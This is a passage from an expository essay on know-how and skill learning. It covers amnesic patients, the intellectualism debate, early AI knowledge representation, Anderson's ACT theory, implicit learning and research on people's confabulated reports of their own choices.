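Stanley and Krakauer dispute premise 2. H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the mirror task, and could not have started without them. Later experiments with similar patients followed the same pattern. For example, Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose function nobody could work out by looking. The patients' movements improved over several days, but only because the experimenters explained the tools again every day. A skilled tennis player does not need to be reminded before each match what a racket is or what the point of the game is.

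Stanley and Krakauer conclude that the patients acquired only the component of skill they call motor acuity, meaning that their movements became smoother and less variable with practice. The other component is knowing which action to choose, and healthy people keep adding to this knowledge. A healthy person who practised with Roy and Park's tools might notice that a certain posture helps and use it again the next day. A patient could not build on such a discovery, even if their movements became just as precise.

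This is a strong objection to the word "wholly" in premise 2, but it works better for some tasks than for others. Learning what a strange tool is for is surely part of knowing how to use it. But the instruction to trace a star in a mirror contains almost no information about how to do it. It was also no more informative on the third day than on the first, so it cannot explain why H.M. did better on the third. An anti-intellectualist can say that H.M. merely learned from the instruction which of his abilities to use. If a pianist forgot she had ever played, but played beautifully as soon as someone asked her to, many people would say she had known how to play all along.

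Studies also differ in whether the patients acquired a skill or a mere habit. *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows* (Franz, 2005) describes research by Squire's group in which two patients with severe amnesia spent weeks learning which object was correct in each of eight pairs. They learned to choose correctly, although they could not describe the task at the start of a session. But their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task, so by Ryle's standard they had acquired a habit. Mirror tracing looks more like a skill, since Gabrieli and colleagues' patients could apply it to a new pattern.

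Another patient's case suggests that amnesia does not neatly separate facts from skills. Emma Gregory and colleagues studied L.S.J., who had been an artist, amateur musician and pilot before her illness. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, she had lost a great deal of factual knowledge, including who had painted famous works, but kept facts related to her skills in art, music, flying and driving. Gregory and colleagues see this as support for Stanley and Krakauer. Facts people use in a skill may be part of that skill and survive with it. But L.S.J. may have kept these facts only because she had used them so often.

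### Corrections that nobody intends

Stanley and Krakauer argue that not everything people learn about movement counts as skill. They cite a 2006 experiment by Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer in which an unintended correction overrode a strategy that participants understood. Participants moved a cursor to targets arranged in a circle. The experimenters rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees anticlockwise, explained this to participants, and advised them to aim at the neighbouring target, 45 degrees clockwise of the one they wanted to hit.

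The strategy worked perfectly at first, but then participants missed the target by more and more. They aimed at the neighbouring target and the cursor went elsewhere, as they intended, but their motor system treated the difference as an error. It shifted the next movement slightly further clockwise, which carried the cursor past the target. This unconscious correction developed about as fast as it does in people who have no strategy.

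The experiment is good evidence that explicit and implicit processes can shape the same movement in conflicting ways, but it does not support premise 2. The participants succeeded immediately because of a fact they had been told, then did worse because of what their motor system learned. It would be odd to call that implicit learning know-how, since it made them less able to do what they were trying to do. Stanley and Krakauer reasonably distinguish it from acquiring a skill.

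Their argument is weaker when they treat H.M.'s mirror drawing as the same sort of adaptation. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* points out that this automatic process works against people in mirror tasks. If a cursor lands to the left of a target, the process shifts the next movement to the right. With left and right reversed, this sends the cursor even further left. Over several days of practice, the harmful correction became weaker on average, although participants differed widely. So H.M. probably did not learn mirror drawing through this process alone. He may have learned to steer by watching the line as he drew, or gradually acquired a new way of controlling his hand. Either would be more like a skill than the drift in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment.

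### Repairing the argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen Fridland and Neil Levy avoid the objection about instructions by replacing premise 2 with the weaker claim that declarative knowledge does not exhaust know-how. H.M.'s improvement supports this claim even if he needed instructions every day. Together with premise 3, this claim implies that know-how involves more than knowledge of facts, but it no longer implies that any know-how can exist without such knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept the weaker conclusion, since they say that knowledge does not exhaust skill. Cath does not accept it, because he thinks procedural representations may be only a prerequisite for know-how.

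Levy also doubts that intellectualists can explain skilled movement by appealing to practical ways of *thinking*, because thinking uses concepts and the representations that control movement do not. For example, a person's motor system can set the force of a grip precisely even if the person has no concept of that exact force. Pavese answers that practical representations need not be conceptual. People can see a shade of red they have no concept of, and their motor system can likewise break a task down into commands they have no concept of. She holds that intellectualists already needed these practical representations to explain how a swimmer's knowledge differs from a beginner's.

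If Pavese is right, premise 3 is false, because some knowledge of facts depends partly on the procedural system. Her account fits a healthy swimmer better than it fits H.M. For nearly a year, his motor system apparently kept a good representation of how to draw in a mirror. For most of that time, nothing else in his mind connected this representation with the task, and he would have denied ever having seen the task. To say that he knew a fact about mirror drawing throughout, Pavese would have to say that the motor representation accounted for almost all of that knowledge. If she says instead that he knew it only after hearing the instructions, he lost his know-how every evening and regained it in a moment each time someone explained the task.

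Felipe De Brigard argued in 2019 that neither side should expect much help from research on memory. He thinks the standard division into declarative and non-declarative systems is probably wrong, so anti-intellectualists should not rely on it, but that the evidence against it does not establish intellectualism either. In his view, the philosophers' terms do not correspond to categories in psychology, and philosophers must restate their dispute in testable terms if they want experiments to settle it. In H.M.'s case, for example, psychologists can measure how many errors he made, how long his improvement lasted and whether he remembered practising, but they cannot tell from these measurements whether he still knew how to draw in a mirror when he was not doing the task.

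## Facts as data and skills as procedures

Computer programmers draw a more exact distinction than philosophers or memory researchers. In a program, a fact is a stored entry, such as one pairing Turin with Italy, and any number of processes can read it. A procedure is a set of steps that runs when certain conditions hold. In the 1970s psychologists borrowed this distinction from artificial intelligence, where researchers had been arguing about which format to use.

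### Telling a program or programming it

In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, presented a plan for a program he called the advice taker. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) observed that people instruct computers mainly by giving commands, but instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and adding a few commands to say what they want. He wanted people to be able to instruct a computer the way they instruct each other.

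His example is a man sitting at his desk at home who wants to go to the airport. The advice taker would hold statements in logical notation, such as *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)* and *at(car, home)*. Other statements would record that one can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county, and that if *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. From these and *want(at(I, airport))*, a general deduction routine would deduce that he could get there by walking to the car and driving. It would then derive a command to walk to the car, which the program would execute.

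McCarthy listed the advantages of statements and commands. Statements have logical consequences, so a program can draw conclusions from a new statement and those it already holds. Their order matters little, so an instructor can easily add one later, and needs to know little about the program's current state. Commands run faster because they already lay out the procedure, and they work on a machine that has no previous knowledge.

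The advice taker needed a built-in routine for making inferences as well as a store of statements. Without that routine it would have done nothing, like Ryle's pupil, who accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion. McCarthy also left open how the program would pick the 16 premises it needed for the airport problem from everything in its memory. He expected any intelligence it had to lie in the procedures that chose the premises. Weatherson's puzzle about how the right fact comes to mind at the right moment was already a practical problem for programmers in 1958.

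In the discussion after McCarthy's talk, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the statement about *at*. If "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy could have chosen a better definition, but general statements still have a real drawback, because a program can combine them in ways their author never considered.

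By 1974 researchers had tried storing knowledge both as facts and as procedures. According to Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), systems that stored knowledge as logical statements were general and modular, since each fact holds whatever else is in the system. But they were so inefficient that they usually handled fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten. An ordinary program spends no time working out what to do next, but it can only do what its programmer planned, and changing one part may disrupt others that rely on it.

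Some researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favoured procedures. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert held that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge in procedural ways, rather than on a few general principles. Winograd's 1975 paper on what he called the declarative–procedural controversy gives the example of a robot that stacks toy blocks, whose knowledge is easiest to describe by writing the program that moves the blocks. In passages quoted in *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* (2012), Winograd also says that knowledge about how to use other knowledge is extremely difficult to state except as part of a particular reasoning process.

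Winograd sought to combine statements and procedures rather than replace statements with procedures. As the review *Representation and Understanding* describes, the second half of his paper tries to do this with frames, which are structured descriptions of kinds of things with procedures attached. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, also wanted to connect facts and procedures more closely, to account for how effective common-sense thought is. The programming language Planner already mixed the two formats. One Planner rule could express that *X* is on *Y* if *X* is on *Z* and *Z* is on *Y*, much as a logical statement would. Another could express that to put *X* on *Y*, the robot should clear *Y*, grasp *X*, move it to *Y* and let go. The system tried either rule whenever it had a goal of the form "*X* is on *Y*".

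Stanley argued in 2011 that this controversy has no bearing on whether know-how is knowledge of facts. A programmer can store the fact that humans are mortal as a statement or as a procedure, and either way the computer derives the same truth, that Socrates is mortal. *Stanley on the Procedural/Declarative Distinction* replies that a procedure can also end in an action, such as moving a block, which is neither true nor false. That is correct, but such a procedure can still contain facts, such as that a block must be clear before another is placed on it. Intellectualists such as Pavese can therefore accept the reply.

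### How practice turns instructions into rules

The psychologist John Anderson used both formats in a single theory of human learning, called ACT. Declarative memory in ACT is a network of facts, whose units are called chunks in later versions. Procedural memory consists of production rules, each with an "if" part and a "then" part. A rule applies when its "if" part matches the contents of working memory, the small amount of information a person has in mind at one time.

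*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981) illustrates such rules with a set of 12 for column addition. To add 614 and 438, the rules first set the goal of working through the columns, starting on the right with a running total of 0. Other rules then add the 4 and the 8 to get 12, write the 2 and carry the 1. The middle column gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and the left column gives 6 + 4 = 10, so the answer is 1,052. This takes 20 rule applications: one to begin, six for each column and one to write the final carried digit.

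A beginner does not have these rules yet. In ACT, learners first store what a teacher tells them as facts, and use very general rules to interpret those facts. Suppose a child knows that 4 + 8 = 12 and has memorised the instruction "If a column adds up to a two-digit number, write the second digit and carry the first." In simplified form, the child might deal with the right-hand column by applying three general rules:

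1. If the goal is to add a column, then recall the sum of its digits. (The child recalls 12.)
2. If you have a sum, then recall the instruction for sums of that length. (The child recalls "write the second digit and carry the first".)
3. If you have an instruction, then follow it. (The child writes 2 and carries 1.)

Practice changes this through what Anderson calls knowledge compilation, which has two parts. One part, composition, merges rules that apply one after the other. It combines "if A then B" and "if C then D" into "if A, and any part of C that B does not supply, then B and D". The child then has a single rule: if the goal is to add a column, and memory holds a sum for its digits and an instruction for sums of that length, then follow the instruction. If every neighbouring pair of rules merged each time someone did the same problem, 20 steps would become 10 the next time and 5 the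 time after.

The merged rule still requires the child to recall two facts. Proceduralization removes this requirement by building the facts into the rule: if the goal is to add a right-hand column that contains 4 and 8, then write 2 and carry 1. The child no longer has to think of the number 12. Anderson's own example is a telephone number that a person dials so often that they use a rule for dialling it instead of recalling the number. He reports knowing some numbers only as dialling rules.

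The compiled rule is fast but narrow. It doesn't help with 12 − 8, for which the child must go back to the fact that 4 + 8 = 12, still available in declarative memory. The rule must also include the words "right-hand", because 4 and 8 make 13 in a column that receives a carried 1, and without that restriction the rule would write a 2 instead of a 3. Anderson thinks compiled rules sometimes lose a necessary check in this way. He suggests this may explain the folk wisdom that trainee pilots make most of their errors between the novice and expert stages.

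### Evidence from practice

Anderson recorded a student thinking aloud while learning to prove that triangles are congruent (the same shape and size). One rule was that two triangles are congruent if two sides and the angle between them are the same in both. On the first problem that needed this rule, the student reread it, matched it to the diagram piece by piece and paused repeatedly. On the fourth such problem, he chose it "right off the top of my head". He was faster, did not reread the rule and matched it in a single step, which Anderson takes as signs of compilation. But the student also said that he was guessing, and that it had to be one of two rules. He may partly have learned what to expect from the textbook's exercises.

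Experiments on memory search provide better evidence. People memorise a few letters and then say whether a test letter is among them. At first, they take longer the more letters they have memorised. After hundreds of trials with the same letters, the number of letters affects their response time much less. ACT explains the change by new rules such as "if the letter is J, say yes", which people can apply without keeping the whole list in mind.

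Practice can also make people worse at finding easy solutions. Abraham Luchins gave students a series of geometry problems in which they had to prove two angles equal by first proving two triangles congruent. The next problem had a much shorter solution, because the same pair of crossing lines formed both angles. Students who had done the series mostly took the long route, while students who had not were much more likely to see the short one. Anderson attributes this to composition, in which the steps of the long route merge into one strong rule. He infers that composition is faster than proceduralization, because about six problems produce the effect, whereas automatic responses in memory search take hundreds of trials.

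With practice, the time people take to do a task typically falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists often describe this with a power law, *T* = *aN*<sup>−b</sup>, where *T* is the time taken on trial *N*, *a* is the time taken on the first trial and *b* measures how fast the person improves. If *a* is 10 seconds and *b* is 0.3, the time is about 5 seconds on the tenth trial, 2.5 on the hundredth and 1.3 on the thousandth. Anderson showed how composition and the gradual strengthening of rules could together produce such a curve. However, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort found in 2000 that an exponential curve usually fits individual people's data better, and that averaging many people's curves can make the result look like a power law. Other theories of practice also predict a curve of roughly this shape, so the speed-up on its own is weak evidence for compilation.

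ACT's more distinctive prediction is that practising a skill in one direction should help little in the other, because a production rule runs only from "if" to "then". Anderson and Jon Fincham tested this in 1994 with examples that paired the times of two events. People practised working out one time from the other, and became faster in the direction they had practised than in the reverse. In 1997 Robert DeKeyser reported similar results for language. He taught 61 people the grammar of a small invented language, then had them practise some rules by understanding sentences and others by producing them. Over eight weeks, each kind of practice mainly improved the skill being practised.

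Facts and skills are not completely separate. Nancy Pennington and colleagues found in 1995 that learning to write short pieces of computer code helped people work out what such code does, and vice versa, more than the theory predicted. People probably learn more about the facts while they practise using them, and can then use those facts for either task.

### Six differences and their exceptions

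Skills also tend to take more trials to learn than facts. Smith observes that people can often learn a fact after hearing it once, but are less likely to learn a skill from a single instruction. Anderson estimates that any significant cognitive skill takes at least a hundred hours to learn reasonably well. But learning time depends heavily on how much of the material is new and how well it connects with what the learner already knows or can do. Most adults can open a childproof bottle after one demonstration, since they can already push and turn, while most children need weeks of drill to learn that 7 × 8 = 56.

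Facts usually have more uses than procedures. A child can use the fact that 4 + 8 = 12 to subtract, check a bill or correct a friend, but can use the compiled rule only to fill in a column. The experiments on direction support this. But the man in Ryle's example who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley can do nothing else with that fact, whereas a person who can read uses that skill for almost everything. Procedures can also become broader. In ACT, a child who has one rule for saying "my coat" and another for "my ball" can form a general rule from what they have in common and use it for any object.

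Speed is a less reliable sign of a procedure than Anderson's theory suggests. In an experiment that Gordon Logan published in 1988, people judged equations such as A + 2 = C, where the number is how many letters to move along the alphabet. They began by counting, so larger numbers took longer. After much practice with the same equations, the size of the number hardly mattered because they remembered the answers. They had become faster by replacing a procedure with stored facts, the reverse of compilation. Skill also involves flexibility and deliberate control, as Conway-Smith (2026) acknowledges in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, which bases a theory of how people learn to control their own thinking on Anderson's account.

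Direction and context can also limit the use of facts. Nearly every adult knows the order of the alphabet, but few can say at once which letter comes before Q. Most have to start from an earlier letter and work forwards. Alan Baddeley and Duncan Godden reported in 1975 that divers who learned words underwater remembered them better there than on land, but a later attempt to repeat the experiment did not find this effect. Trained responses vary in how much they depend on context. The habits of Squire's two amnesic patients failed in a new format, but mirror tracing carried over to a new pattern.

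Anderson argues that facts are easier to revise than procedures. He imagines telling a gullible child, "If you want something then you can assume it has happened." If this became a production rule, the child would never again try to get anything. If the child stores it as a fact, the child can notice that it conflicts with other knowledge and mark it as false. Anderson therefore thinks new information should enter memory as facts, which a person can hold without letting them control behaviour. The behaviour of Luchins's students supports the claim that procedures are harder to override, since they kept using a long method when a shorter one was easy to see.

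However, people do not always discard a false fact so easily. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read about a warehouse fire, including that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders. They later read a correction saying that the cupboard had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained the fire. Some motor learning, by contrast, changes quickly, like the unintended drift in Mazzoni and Krakauer's cursor experiment.

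People also expect to forget facts and skills differently. They expect a name either to come to mind or not, and a skill to become slower and clumsier but return with a little practice. This is partly true. In 1962 Edwin Fleishman and James Parker reported that people who had learned to control a simulated aircraft display lost almost none of the skill after more than a year without practice. But people who have learned CPR often perform the steps noticeably worse within months. The aircraft task required continuous adjustment, with each movement leading to the next, while CPR requires separate steps in the right order, and these are easier to leave out.

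Facts can last for decades too. In a 1984 study, Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people on Spanish they had studied at school or college up to 50 years before. They had forgotten a great deal in the first few years, but much of what remained was still there some 25 years later, though most of them had hardly used it. Forgotten facts can also come back quickly with practice. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in 1885 that he could relearn lists of meaningless syllables faster than he had first learned them, including lists he could no longer recite.

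## What people can report about their own skills

If Anderson is right that practice builds facts into rules, people may become less able to describe what they do as they get better at it. A cyclist who tries to explain how she keeps her balance may find nothing to say, or she may confidently give a false answer. Whether people can state what they have learned is therefore a separate question from whether their after-the-fact reports of how or why they did something are true.

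### Looking outward for an answer

People can often find out what they believe without examining themselves. To find out whether she believes it will rain, Anna looks at the clouds and considers whether it will. If she concludes that it will, she can say that she believes so. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed this out in 1982, and philosophers call the method transparent because a person answers a question about her own mind by answering one about the world. It works because Anna's conclusion about the weather determines what she believes about it.

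Anna cannot use the same method to find out how she keeps her balance on a bicycle. She can think about how a bicycle stays upright, and she may get the answer right. In 1958 Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had turned to philosophy, described what a rider must do. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider turns the handlebars to that side, and riding in a curve pushes the bicycle back up. For a given lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve need be only a quarter as sharp. From this Anna can learn what every successful rider does, but not whether she relies on her eyes, her inner ear or the pressure on her hands. If she gets the physics wrong, she can still report her belief truthfully, and she will ride as well as ever.

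### Letter strings and a sugar factory

Psychologists have tried to measure the gap between what people learn and what they can state. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The rules worked like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, where any route from the entrance to the exit spells a permitted string. Reber then told participants that rules existed, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings into permitted and forbidden ones. *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that participants sorted 69% of the new strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

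People in such experiments can state part of what they have learned. In 1989 Robert Mathews and colleagues had participants sort 800 strings and, after every ten, write instructions for someone else. People who had only these instructions sorted the strings well above chance, but never as well as those who had written them. In 1991 Dienes, Broadbent and Berry applied participants' stated rules directly to the strings. The rules gave 53% correct answers, compared with the participants' 63%.

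David Shanks and Mark St. John objected in 1994 that experimenters had been comparing a sensitive test of performance with a much less sensitive test of awareness. Someone sorting letter strings might have twenty faint suspicions about which letters may follow which, and each could tip a decision without seeming worth writing down. They therefore required a test of awareness to cover the information that guides performance and to detect everything the person consciously knows. When Don Dulany and colleagues had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, the marks accounted for how well those people sorted the strings. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated unconscious learning.

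Dienes and Berry accept much of this criticism but propose testing instead whether people know that they know. In a 1992 experiment by Chan, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.54 for people who had looked for rules and 0.20 for people who had only memorised the examples, although both groups sorted equally well. In another experiment, people still scored well above chance on strings for which they said they were purely guessing. This is good evidence that people can have knowledge without realising it. But someone who thinks she is guessing may still be able to state what she knows if an experimenter persuades her to put her guesses into words.

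Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, used a task closer to a practical skill. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at a target level by changing the number of workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the simulation:

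*P*<sub>t</sub> = 2*W*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t−1</sub>

Here *P* is output in thousands of tons, *W* is the workforce in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. If the factory last produced 5,000 tons and the participant now employs 800 workers, it produces 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two thirds of trials, the program moves the result up or down by 1,000 tons. To aim for 9,000 tons after an output of 5,000, someone who knew the equation could take the midpoint of 5 and 9, which is 7, and employ 700 workers. Participants did not know the equation, and the same workforce gave them different results at different times.

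With practice, participants got better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Explaining the principles to them improved their answers but not their performance. Those who ran the factory best gave worse answers than the others, which suggested that two kinds of learning were competing.

Buchner and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the last result. The questionnaire drew on all 144 combinations of the factory's previous output and workforce. Good controllers soon reach the target and then keep seeing the same few combinations, while poor controllers see many more. In their experiments, people who controlled the factory well had seen fewer different combinations, and people who had seen fewer answered fewer questions correctly.

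Other researchers showed that people do much better when the questions describe situations they have met. They may simply remember which workforce worked in which situation, without having learned a general rule. So the questionnaire had left out the information they were using, as Shanks and St. John suspected. However, a 1989 experiment with the factory task and a similar one is harder to explain this way, because learners could do the task some time before they could tell anyone how. They wrote instructions after every ten trials, and these helped other people only if they were written about 40 trials after the learners' own performance had improved.

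### Where a catcher looks

Catching a ball makes a better test, because researchers know a good deal about what controls it and people learned it long before they came to the laboratory. Suppose a ball leaves the thrower's hand at the height of the catcher's eyes, travels forward at speed *u* and reaches the catcher after time *T*. Ignoring air resistance, at time *t* the ball is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) above eye level, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *u*(*T* − *t*) away. Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the angle at which the catcher looks up:

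tan α = *gt* / 2*u*

The tangent of the catcher's angle of gaze grows steadily until the ball arrives. For a ball thrown at 45 degrees, the angle is about 14 degrees a quarter of the way through the flight, 27 degrees halfway, 37 degrees after three quarters and almost 45 degrees at the end. The catcher's gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly, even while the ball is falling. If the angle starts to drop, the ball will land in front of the catcher, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go overhead. Players run at whatever speed keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate.

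Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who thought themselves good at ball games how they knew whether to run forwards or backwards to catch a ball. Only one, a physics student who was working the problem out on the spot, mentioned the angle of gaze, and got it wrong. Some of the others credited "experience", and the rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight. But fielders set off in the right direction before the ball reaches that point, and they see nothing that marks when it does.

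In a second experiment, 24 students imagined watching five kinds of throw and described how their gaze would move. They were up to 98% accurate for some throws but only 28% accurate for a ball caught at eye level, mostly because they thought their gaze would rise and then fall. They were just as confident about this throw as about the others. A player who ran in a way that made their gaze rise and then fall would miss the ball.

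For a sensitive test, Reed and colleagues then had nine students catch real balls while attending to their gaze, and choose from seven descriptions of how it moved straight after each throw. They compared each student's choice with a film of the catch closest to eye level. One student chose "up at a decreasing rate", six said that their gaze went up and then stayed constant, and two said that it dropped sharply at the end. The six were not far wrong, since the angle of gaze changes slowly late in the flight. The two who reported a drop, and the students in the second experiment who imagined one, are stronger evidence that people can misdescribe their own skill.

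Players may instead control something that is only correlated with the angle. Reed and colleagues reply that it would have to be so closely correlated that anyone who consciously knew it could easily work out how the angle changes. That seems too optimistic, because working this out takes some geometry. In the last experiment, though, participants didn't need to work it out, because they had just looked at the ball.

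The film recorded the line from the catcher's eyes to the ball but not where the catcher was looking, and people do not always keep their eyes on the ball. In 2000 Michael Land and Peter McLeod recorded the eye movements of three cricket batsmen. Each watched the ball leave the bowling machine, then quickly moved his eyes to where he expected it to bounce (an anticipatory saccade) and kept them there until it arrived. Yet coaches tell children to watch the ball all the way, and many good players believe that they do.

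### Reasons made up afterwards

The fielders who talked about the highest point of the flight seem to have reported a theory instead of an observation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people do this whenever they explain their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings had the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when an interviewer asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

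In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the proportion of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

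Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it. If so, an outsider should give the same explanations. They had students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the extract without it predicted almost the same effect. On this account, people's explanations can be true, but only because a plausible cause is often the real one.

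These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they did not want to look silly. The students' reasons were not necessarily false either, since Tide's fame could have helped bring it to mind even if the word pair was decisive.

Three decades later, in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) complained that the earlier article was among the most cited on consciousness but had not led to a programme of experiments. They took up the work by studying choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have been given something they did not choose. In an experiment published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found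 more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had, as when one man said he liked earrings although the woman he had chosen wore none.

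Such a reason cannot have caused the choice, so the man's report was a confabulation, a sincere but false account made up from what seems plausible. Raters found the explanations of swapped and genuine choices about equally emotional, specific and certain. A fluent and confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that someone remembers the real reason, though this does not show that people also make up their reasons when nobody has tricked them.

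Confabulation is easiest to recognise in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw where his left hemisphere could see it and a snowy scene where only his right hemisphere could. His right hand then chose a chicken from a set of pictures, and his left hand chose a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, but he explained at once that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The case shows how readily someone can explain a choice without knowing its cause, but not how often people with intact connections do so.

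### When people report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what people attended to and when they report it. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 while thinking aloud may say "four sixes are 24, carry the two". Such reports are generally reliable because she is only putting into words what she already has in mind. They are less reliable when she has to explain why she did something, or when she never attended to the process. If a friend asks for her mother's maiden name, for example, the name simply comes to her. Similarly, the shoppers saw where the stockings lay but had no thoughts about position to report.

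In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best compared 94 sets of results and found that thinking aloud hardly affected how well people did a task, whereas having to explain themselves did change their performance. This makes thinking aloud a useful method, but it does not show that the reports are complete.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) distinguishes a mental process from its causes and argues that Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study tested only whether people know the causes. A shopper may correctly report that she compared how the pairs felt and settled on the last one, without knowing why the last one felt better. This is a fair limit on what the study proves, but people who ask "Why did you choose it?" normally want to know the cause, and the shoppers were wrong about that.

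The best evidence that people can report how they choose comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between two homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then stated how much each feature had mattered. The researchers also estimated this from the choices themselves. For the average participant, the stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a similar study of films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44.

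Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers did worse, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. That counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about such matters than an outsider.

Participants may have worked out how much the kitchen had mattered by considering how much a good kitchen matters in a home, rather than by watching themselves choose. This is the transparent method again, and it gives the right answer as long as people choose according to what they value. Observers cannot use it, which would explain why they did worse. But it would not reveal an influence that the participant did not regard as a reason, such as a home's position on the screen. The list of nine features included no such influence, so the results are compatible with the stocking study.

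People may be worse at reporting what drives other kinds of choices. For a student thesis, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that differed in nine respects. Only 12.9% gave their top ranking to the feature that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Each person made few choices, though, so some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in estimating what mattered to them.

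### What experts leave out

Teachers need to say what they do in enough detail for someone else to do it. In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a 46-item list compiled from interviews with those surgeons and three others. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

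These percentages are rough because there were only three teachers. The list also combined the knowledge of six people, so a surgeon who left out an item may not have used it. Even so, the surgeons left out clinical facts more often than actions, which does not fit a simple division between facts that experts can state and skills that they cannot. In the later interviews, they described 44% of the items unprompted and 66% after detailed questioning, so much of what they had left out was knowledge they could state but had not thought to mention.

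How people learn a skill also affects how much they can say about it. Reed and colleagues cite experiments by Richard Masters in which people learned golf putting while doing another task. These learners could report few rules for what they had learned, presumably because the other task kept them from forming and testing any.

### Does factual knowledge have to be statable?

Some philosophers have used such cases against intellectualism. They argue that people can always state the facts they know, but many cannot state how they swim or catch, so their know-how is not knowledge of facts. The surgeons make this argument look doubtful, because they failed to state facts they evidently knew. A defender of the argument can answer that factual knowledge only has to be statable in principle, with enough time and the right questions. But people also say that a baby knows its mother is in the room,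 and a baby cannot state this no matter what it is asked.

Polanyi is the usual authority on knowledge that people cannot state. In 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a remark that Nisbett and Wilson reversed for their title. One of his examples is that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness can convey a face to the police by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths, but Polanyi pointed out that the witness cannot say how they match the pictures to the remembered face. He thought that people using a skill rely on details while they attend to something else. Someone driving in a nail feels the hammer in her palm but attends to the nail, and a pianist who starts to attend to his fingers may have to stop playing.

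This describes skilled action well, but what the pianist knows could still be a fact. Polanyi stated the cyclist's rule in a sentence, and argued that cyclists do not know the sentence and would not ride better if they did. So the rule is tacit for most riders, though not for everyone, and an intellectualist can hold that riders know the same truth in a form they cannot put into words.

Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that explaining how to tie shoelaces is a separate accomplishment from tying them. A man who ties his laces every morning may be unable to explain how he does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requiring people to be able to state what they know confuses the two. If the man lacks the skill of explaining, his failure to explain is not evidence that he lacks the facts. Fodor thought that psychologists could credit him with tacit knowledge of the rules for tying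 laces if the best account of how he ties them was a program containing those rules.

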